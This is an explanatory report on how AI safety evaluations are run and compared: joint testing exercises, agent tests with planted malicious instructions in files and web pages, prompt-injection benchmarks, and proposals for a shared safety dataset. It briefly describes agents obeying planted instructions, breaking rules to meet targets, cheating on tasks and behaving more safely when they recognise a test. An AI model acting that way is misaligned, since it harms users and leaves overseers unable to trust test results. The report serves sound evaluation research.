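| Unacceptable, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable, according to the AI scorer | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to humans | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals, according to the AI scorer | 67 | 150 |

The humans rejected every reply that the AI scorer rejected, so the scorer's only errors were accepting replies that the humans found unacceptable. It accepted 40 such replies from the first system and 19 from the second. As a result, the second system's acceptable rate was 12.8 points higher than the first's by the human scores, but only 7.5 points higher by the AI scores. Using the same AI scorer for both systems would not have removed its bias from the comparison.

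The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and individual reviewers changed their minds when they saw a reply again. Reviewers could also see the AI scorer's verdict before giving their own, which may have increased agreement between the two. The level of agreement also depends on which judgement is compared. In French, humans and the AI scorer agreed in 97% of cases on whether a reply was acceptable, but disagreed about refusals on 8% of the prompts from two of the datasets.

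### Agents tested on fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested agents instead of conversations. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore ran two models as agents, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B), in English and eight other languages. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email or banking functions. Two other models, C and D, acted as AI scorers. This time the institutes left the AI scorers' verdicts off the main review sheet to reduce their influence on the reviewers, who could still consult them.

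The tests used three kinds of task, each with its own criterion for passing. If the user asked for something malicious, the agent had to refuse. If a harmless task involved a file or web page with a planted malicious instruction, the agent had to do the task and ignore the instruction. If a harmless request was unclear or carelessly risky, the agent had to complete it safely or ask for clarification. In the last two cases, an outright refusal counted as a failure.

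| Language | Model A pass rate | Model B pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | 52% | 25% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | 39% | 27% |
| Telugu | About 33% | About 14% |

(The Japanese and Mandarin figures come from combining the rates for each kind of task. The Telugu figures are approximate because its section gives only the drop from English.)

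With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the ranking of the languages in the middle is unreliable. The gap between the two models is larger than most gaps between languages. English was Model A's best language but not Model B's.

Korea's reviewers compared verdicts on the same tasks in English and Korean, which is more informative than comparing two averages. The agent passed in English and failed in Korean in 50 cases, and did the reverse in only nine. Random variation between runs should produce about as many cases of each kind, so it is unlikely to explain the imbalance. Translation could still be the cause, since the institutes had to translate parts of the tools as well as the prompts, and a mismatch between the two could break a task.

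Weak ability in a language can also make a model look safe. Model B did better in Farsi than in English on harmless tasks, even when they contained a planted instruction. Canada's reviewers suspected that the model was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

### Different pass rates for English

Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's verdicts on the English tasks, and several institutes' sections give English pass rates for comparison. These rates should agree, because the main exercise had one run per model and language. For Model A, however, Canada's section gives 57.1%, Korea's 59.5% and France's 60%, a spread of only about four or five tasks.

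The results differ more on smaller groups of tasks. Of the 25 English tasks that were harmless but unclear or risky, Australia reports that Model B passed three (12%), while Japan reports that it passed seven (28%). Australia attributes most of the failures to the model not managing to use its tools. If the two institutes did judge the same runs, the 16-point difference came from human review alone.

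Results may also differ because of how institutes count runs that nobody could assess. Reviewers could mark a run "NA", for example after a technical failure, and some did so more readily than others. The official definition keeps these runs in the total, which lowers the pass rate. If an agent passes 89 of 156 tasks and six runs are marked NA, its pass rate is 57.1% by that definition but 59.3% if an institute leaves those six out. This difference in counting could produce a gap like the one between Canada's and France's figures, though Seah and colleagues do not say what caused that gap.

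Two fraud tasks are also unaccounted for. The dataset list adds up to 79 fraud tasks and 79 leak tasks, but Kenya's section gives 77 fraud tasks and 79 leak tasks, which matches the total of 156.

### The right total from the wrong verdicts

Depending on the language, Model C disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of the tasks they could assess, and Model D on 23% to 41%. Both usually erred by being too lenient. They sometimes passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which the humans counted as partial compliance.

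These rates don't show how much an overall score would change, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Japan's section has enough data to calculate the change for one agent and one AI scorer in English.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passes according to humans | Passes according to the AI scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless task with a planted instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
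| Harmless but unclear or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The AI scorer and the human reviewers both arrived at a pass rate of 56.4%, but they must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks. An institute that used the AI scorer instead of human reviewers would have published the same overall pass rate but drawn the wrong conclusion about where the agent was weak. The two overall pass rates would also have differed with another mix of tasks. On the malicious requests alone, the AI scorer would have given 66% and the humans 49%.

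France's institute recommended separate pass rates for each kind of task because a pass means something different in each. Korea's institute suggested reporting the refusal rate on its own.

### Why 99% and 57% are not a before and after

Seah and colleagues note that the best results in the earlier conversational exercise reached about 99%. The best overall rates in the third exercise were lower, at 57% for Model A and 35% for Model B, but this difference does not by itself show that agents are far less safe than chatbots.

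But the 99% is a best result for part of the test, while the 57% and 35% are each model's best result for a whole language. The best results for parts of the test in the third exercise were about 60% to 70%, and even these depend on how finely the tasks are divided. For example, Kenya reports that Model A passed all 13 of the Kiswahili fraud tasks with a planted instruction. The averages over languages are a more natural comparison. They were 85% and 74% for the two systems in the second exercise, and 46% and 23% in the third.

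Those averages are not directly comparable either, because the exercises tested different systems on different risks and counted different things as a pass. In the third exercise, an agent could fail because it could not work a tool, which a chatbot does not have to do. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such failures. Seah and colleagues think the lower rates may still point to greater safety problems in agents. That is plausible, but measuring the difference would require running the same systems on conversational and agentic versions of the same requests.

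### Cybersecurity settings and repeated attempts

The cybersecurity part came closest to being a single test run by several institutes. The EU's AI Office ran it with the UK and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two open models, E and F, on 40 difficult tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. In these tasks, the agent has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text.

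The institutes first ran a common baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each then changed different settings. The baseline was meant to confirm that their set-ups matched, but the results pool all the institutes' runs, so the spread between institutes is unknown.

Most of the changes had little effect. In a statistical model of all the variations, changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered most. Doubling the token limit hardly helped. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself.

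Temperature was the exception. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15, while Model F's was much less sensitive. A likely reason is that Model F had additional settings that stopped it from choosing very unlikely words, and Model E did not. Agreeing on "the same temperature" therefore did not give both models the same amount of randomness. (The exercise's summary of findings names Model F as the sensitive one, which contradicts the detailed results.)

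Repeating the attempts reduced the uncertainty in the success rate up to about five attempts per task, after which it levelled off. If tasks have an average variance of $w$ between attempts, the part of the standard error that comes from random variation between runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w}{nk}}$$

for $n$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each. With 79 tasks and an invented $w$ of 0.1, this is 3.6 points for one attempt, 1.6 for five and 1.1 for ten. The second five attempts cost as much as the first five and gain half a point.

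The score on about half of the 79 Intercode tasks would depend on how a tester combines the attempts. Model F solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39.

### Tasks that could not be solved as intended

Some failures came from the test environment. In one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts, and at least one agent could not download a file that was available through an ordinary web browser. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

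A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues say testers should exclude results affected by mistakes in the instructions and consider excluding tasks on which agents repeatedly fail because of the environment. They did not adopt a common rule, and the choice could greatly affect the results.

In the prompt experiment, Model E's baseline score on Intercode was 67.5% and Model F's was 56.5%. If one institute kept every attempt and another dropped all the failures that the search had flagged, at the same rates, the second would report about 70% for Model E and 68% for Model F. Model E's lead would shrink from 11 points to 2.

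The second institute would be removing too many attempts, since some of the flagged ones would have failed anyway and the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. Keeping every attempt, though, would count failures caused by missing files against the models. A fairer rule would exclude a faulty task for both models, including any successful attempts at it.

### Separating the institutes from the languages

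Only the first exercise measured how much institutes' results differ on the same test. Unintended differences between the institutes led to a gap of 6.5 points, and deliberate ones led to a gap of 9.4 points. Both figures come from one model and three institutes. The institutes knew they would compare results and met every week, so they probably found problems that testers working separately would have missed.

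In the later exercises, the translators and reviewers usually changed with the language. In the third exercise, for example, Canada handled Farsi and Telugu, while France handled French. If France's reviewers were more lenient, responses in French would look safer. Having two institutes independently translate and review the same language would separate the effect of the language from that of the people handling it, and only the English results come close to this.

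Seah and colleagues describe the purpose of the tests as understanding problems of method, and the organisers did not set out to rank systems or languages. The results suit that purpose well, because a single example is enough to show that a token limit or a mistranslated word can change a score. Estimating how often this happens, or how large the effect usually is, would take many more systems and tasks than the tests included.

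The 2026 versions of the second and third reports contain no new round of tests. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* links to versions from mid-2025. The network has since published a best-practice document, which the UK AI Security Institute (2026) presents. The network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise by October 2026.

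## Whether a shared AI safety dataset would give comparable results

Organisations that test AI systems for safety mostly use different tests, and those tests often rank the systems differently. With a shared dataset, every system would at least be asked the same questions. The comparability of the scores would also depend on what else the teams share.

### How little current safety tests agree

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such benchmarks and reports results for twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions planted in the data it reads, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target. The four benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance.

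The measure of agreement was Kendall's $W$. To calculate it, one ranks the models on each benchmark and adds up each model's ranks. If $R_i$ is the total for model $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average total, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

for $m$ benchmarks and $n$ models without ties. The calculation covered eleven models, because one of the twelve had no AgentHarm score. Four identical rankings would give totals of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44, and $W$ would be 1. If the rankings are unrelated, high and low ranks tend to cancel and the totals bunch around 24. $W$ doesn't fall to 0 in that case, because random rankings agree a little by accident. Its average is then $1/m$, or 0.25 here.

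Li, Fung and colleagues report a $W$ of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.94, which means random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Recalculating $W$ from their published scores, with tied models sharing a rank and the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19. This is also below 0.25, so the conclusion does not change.

However, four benchmarks are very few, and one of them, InjecAgent, contributed almost nothing because ten of the eleven models scored 0 on it. The table shows the share of unsafe results for five of the models.

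| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. These rankings are compatible if the benchmarks measure separate weaknesses. Teams using a shared dataset that covers several risks should therefore report a score for each risk, because a single total would depend mainly on how many items covered each one.

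The difference between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain, because both cover planted instructions. Three models failed every AgentDojo case and no InjecAgent case. Li, Fung and colleagues think the 100% failure rates reflect a real weakness in the models, partly because the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces. But a scoring fault common to all the workplaces would also produce similar rankings. The two benchmarks also use different attacks, so their target quantities differ even though they address the same risk.

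Shared names can hide such differences. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that the same metric name often refers to different measurements. A "safety score" may measure whether a model withholds forbidden information, or it may be a weighted rating of medical safety. Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on whether the requests are harmful. Solanke gives examples but does not count how often metrics share a name but measure different things. The catalogue also lists 137 benchmarks with stale code repositories, which makes it harder for a second team to run the same test.

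Companies may not use published benchmarks much. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said their internal evaluations used deliberate attacks, user logs and feedback, not published benchmarks. Several developers did not know whether anybody used their published benchmarks. Five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't represent the whole field, but their accounts suggest that publishing another dataset would not be enough to make it a common standard.

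### Sharing questions and sharing outcomes

AI teams that share test items still produce their own outcomes, so sharing the items removes only the differences between questions. If the teams also shared transcripts (complete records of what the system did in each run), they would be in nearly the same position as the earthquake teams. Any remaining gap between their scores would then come from scoring, exclusion choices or the final calculation.

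Suppose that differences in harness spread the teams' scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, chance adds 1, scoring adds 2 and exclusions add 1.5. These are invented values, and the four effects are unrelated. With shared items, the standard deviation of the scores is

$$\sqrt{4^2+1^2+2^2+1.5^2}\approx 4.8.$$

With shared transcripts, only the last two terms remain and it falls to 2.5. The other two effects still change the scores, but by the same amount for every team, so comparing the scores cannot reveal them. The same was true of the errors the earthquake models shared.

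For a similar reason, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) covers only benchmarks that run in Inspect, a widely used testing framework. Using a common framework makes variation in harnesses and test environments less likely to affect the analysis.

Transcripts also go out of date, because each one describes one version of a system in one harness. When the company updates the system, somebody has to run the test again, whereas an earthquake recording from 1999 is still useful for predicting the next earthquake. A second team cannot extend an old run either, so if an agent hit its token limit halfway through a task, no scoring method can establish whether it would have finished safely.

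One transcript per item also can't show how consistent a system is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study that ran 14 models five times on each task. An agent with a 70% success rate may always fail the same 30% of tasks, or it may fail any task now and then. A single run of each task would give about the same score in both cases. Developers can work on a fixed set of failures, but unpredictable ones are harder to guard against.

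Shared transcripts are therefore most useful for measuring how much scoring and exclusions affect results. To measure the effect of the harness, at least some teams must also run the items themselves.

### Three ways to set the rules

Organisers of a shared safety dataset could fix everything, fix only the items, or combine a required test with a free one.

| Design | What becomes comparable | Main cost |
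|---|---|---|
| Fix the items, harness, settings, scorer and exclusions | Different systems in that set-up | The scores apply to one set-up, and every team shares its faults |
| Fix the items and leave the rest free | The questions, but not necessarily the scores | Nobody can separate the effects of harness, scoring and exclusions |
| Require a score on a common subset with a standard harness, and allow a free score with logged exclusions | Systems on the required score, and the reasons for gaps between free scores | More runs, and continuing work on the harness and the log |

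Teams' results agree most closely when the organisers fix every choice. To do that, the organisers would need to distribute working software instead of written instructions, because no more than about a third of the teams in the experiment on US immigration policy applied an agreed definition exactly. Even then, the result may depend on an unfortunate choice of set-up. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by at least 36 points between two harnesses at the same reasoning effort, and neither score was a mistake.

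If only the items are fixed, each team can look for the harness that suits the system best. This is useful for testing whether a system has a dangerous ability. An attacker will not keep to a standard harness, so the highest score that any team obtains without cheating or scoring errors is more relevant than the average. However, the design is poor for ranking systems. In the first joint exercise by government institutes, differences in prompting alone produced a gap of 9.4 points for one model.

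The combined design keeps both kinds of information. The organisers choose the common subset at random before anyone runs a test, and every team uses the same scorer. A team may exclude items from its free score only after running them, and it logs each excluded item with the reason and the result so that others can add the result back in.

In an invented example, the dataset has 1,000 items and the common subset has 400. Team A tests system X, and team B tests system Y.

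| Share of items passed | Team A, system X | Team B, system Y |
|---|---|---|
| Common subset, standard harness | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Common subset, team's own harness | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| All 1,000 items, team's own harness | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Free score, after exclusions | 90.0% | 87.0% |

Team A left out 50 items, 7 of which X had passed. Team B left out 10, 2 of which Y had passed. The log shows that X's three-point lead in the free scores comes entirely from these exclusions. A reader who saw only those scores would think that X was better.

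Readers who disagree with the teams' exclusions can also use the log to recalculate the results. Suppose an independent reviewer accepts that 20 of team A's excluded items are faulty and rejects all the other exclusions from both teams. If X had passed 3 of those 20 items and Y had passed 4, removing them for both systems would leave each with 859 passes out of 980, or 87.7%.

Y still leads by five points on the required score. If the two systems get different results on 15% of the 400 items, the standard deviation of that gap is about 1.9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With a common subset of only 100 items, the standard deviation would be 3.9 points, and the same lead would be weak evidence that Y is better.

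The system that scores better in the standard harness may not be the safer one in use. X scored six points lower in the standard harness than in its own, and Y only one point lower, so Y's lead may matter little to someone who will use each system in its own harness. The design reveals this difference but not which harness is more relevant. It also requires 1,400 runs per team instead of 1,000, and companies could start tuning their systems to the standard harness.

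### What current proposals say about exclusions

Several organisations have proposed common practices for AI testing, but these deal more with recording how a test was run than with what a team may leave out.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's comment quotes the draft's advice to consider reporting results for each item as well as the total, and describes the release of transcripts as an "emerging practice" in the draft. Both practices make exclusions easier to check, though neither is a rule about exclusions. With results for each item, a reader can restore an item that a team dropped or drop one that it kept.

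The same comment shows why the total alone is not enough, since one exclusion can affect two measures from the same test quite differently. The researchers found marking errors in τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customer service requests. When they used only tasks they had checked, almost every agent scored better on predictability, or how well an agent can tell when it will fail. An agent that confidently solves a task but is wrongly marked as failing looks overconfident, so a marking error can distort this measure more than it distorts accuracy.

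The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, agreed on common principles in December 2025 and followed with fuller guidance in July 2026. The guidance treats the choice of items as part of the test protocol. Under the guidance, testers should keep full logs, record which settings they tried and discarded, document any problem they find, and then consider rerunning the affected part. There is no general rule in the guidance for when a tester may drop an item or a run.

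That omission can change results substantially. For example, the network recommends searching transcripts for cheating but does not specify how to count the runs in which a system cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the way those runs were counted changed METR's estimate from about 11 hours to more than 270.

One of the network's recommendations could even increase the spread between teams' scores. The network advises testers who adjust prompts or settings to do so on one part of the data and report the score on another, typically 20% to 30% of the items. This is sensible, because tuning a prompt on the reported items inflates the score. But if the benchmark has no ready-made split, each tester creates one. Two testers who each reserve a random 250 of 1,000 items will have about 62 in common. For a system that passes 80% of the full set, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation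 of about 3.1 points, even if both got the same result on every shared item. The organisers of a shared dataset could prevent this by publishing one split for everyone.

The guidance is also narrower than a safety dataset would have to be. It mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out deliberate attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave.

Gertler and colleagues propose a portable harness specification, which would describe a harness precisely enough for another team to rebuild it. This would make the "standard harness" of the third design practical, but it would not determine which completed runs belong in the score, so organisers would still need to add an exclusion rule.

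Li, Fung and colleagues propose a minimum reporting standard with eight parts. Benchmark developers would report, among other things, the kind of attack the benchmark assumes, how often a system refuses harmless requests, and how much results vary between runs. None of the eight parts covers excluded items or runs. Their own comparison shows why such a part would be useful. They used a harder version of InjecAgent because the ordinary version gave results near zero for most models, and they ran 50 of its cases. They explain both choices, so readers can take them into account, but their proposed standard would not require another team to explain such choices.

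*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, includes a good example of an exclusion log. The log lists the benchmarks and parts of benchmarks left out of the analysis, with reasons such as missing licences and saturation. A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer separates high-scoring models. Leaving out saturated benchmarks makes sense in a study of how benchmarks correlate, because a score that hardly varies cannot correlate with anything.

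The same exclusion would be more questionable for a safety dataset. Suppose a system passes 800 of 1,000 items, including 300 that every system passes. If the organisers drop those 300 because they no longer help to rank systems, the score falls from 80% to 71.4% although the system has not changed. The organisers would also no longer be able to tell if a later system failed the dropped items.

### Leaked items and systems that recognise tests

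The most common worry about any public dataset is that companies will train on it, deliberately or by accident. One developer interviewed by Li, Tang and colleagues thought a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it, and he gives each of his datasets an expiry date. Leaks damage comparisons between systems even when every testing team gets the same score for a given system. If a system passes 70% of unfamiliar items but has already seen a fifth of the test and passes all of that fifth, it scores 76%. It would rank above a system that had seen none of the items and passed 74%.

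Organisers can keep the items private, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation. The programme shows that a central body can do this, but its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, not the safety of AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Items may still leak over time, and replacing them makes old and new scores hard to compare. Running several systems on both the old and new sets during the changeover would at least show how much harder or easier the new set is.

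A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report any signs of this, but warns that a system may recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose one system behaves unsafely in 10% of real cases, but recognises half the test items and behaves safely on those. It will score 5% and look safer than a system that behaves unsafely in 7% of cases and recognises no test items.

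An AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and a widely used dataset probably makes this more likely because its format becomes familiar. Two teams testing the same system could still agree closely, so comparing their results would not reveal the problem. It would help to vary the settings in which the items appear and to compare the results with records of real use, but neither guarantees that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

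### Disagreement about what counts as harm

A shared scorer makes marking consistent, but people may reject its definition of harm. One developer told Li, Tang and colleagues that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on which replies were harmful in mental health conversations. His team held training sessions and several rounds of marking to improve agreement. Another developer saw disagreement as useful information because, for example, stereotypes differ between parts of the world.

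Benchmark developers often deal with disagreement among reviewers by leaving out borderline cases, which can change what the benchmark measures before any testing team receives the data. Suppose reviewers agree on 700 of 1,000 items and disagree on 300, and a majority vote decides the correct verdict for the disputed items. A system that passes 95% of the clear items and 65% of the disputed ones scores 86% on the full set, but 95% if the developers remove the disputed items. All the teams would then report 95%, and a reader might not realise that the figure covers only clear-cut cases.

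Groups that share transcripts can keep the disputed items. Each group can mark the same replies under its own stated definitions, and readers can see how much the score depends on the definition. This takes more of reviewers' time but doesn't require any new runs. It won't produce a single agreed safety score, and where people's values differ, there may not be one.

The importance of each kind of harm is also open to dispute. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. Yu and colleagues suggest taking real use into account with the formula

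$$\text{estimated frequency} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of real requests}.$$

The paper applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. In a benchmark, the model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. The formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 requests of all kinds, and about one unrefused request for sexual content in 110. The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, which does not match its formula. The estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800, although the failure rates in the benchmark differ by a factor of 7.

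One harmful reply about suicide may matter more than many sexual ones, so the ground rules would have to state whether the score weights items equally, by frequency or by severity. Publishing a separate result for each kind of harm lets readers apply other weights.

### Dangerous items and a shared blind spot

Organisers cannot safely publish every safety test question about weapons or cyberattacks. Transcripts can be more dangerous than the questions, because the transcript of a failed test may contain the harmful answer. This limits the strongest version of the proposal, in which every team receives every transcript.

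A trusted body could hold the dataset and run the teams' harnesses and scoring programs on it. The teams would receive a verdict for each item, with items identified only by code number, so they could compare scores and test the effect of excluding items without seeing the contents. But a team that can't read an item can't tell whether it is faulty. OpenAI's auditors found the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified by examining the tasks. A secret dataset would therefore need a few outside reviewers with full access and the authority to mark items as faulty for all teams.

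Finally, if all teams rely on one dataset, they may all miss the same risks. Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks as tests of known risks with predefined triggers, and only two as attempts to discover unforeseen risks. A shared dataset assembled from existing benchmarks would probably have the same gap. Systems could improve steadily on it, and all the teams could agree on the results, while a risk outside the dataset grew.

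Li, Fung and colleagues recommend a common suite of 8 to 10 benchmarks that together cover all the main categories of risk. A suite would be broader than any single test, but its developers could still overlook the same things. Organisers could reduce that danger by using the shared dataset only for comparison and asking each team to spend part of its effort on its own tests. Those results would be harder to compare between teams, but they could reveal failures that the common items cannot detect.
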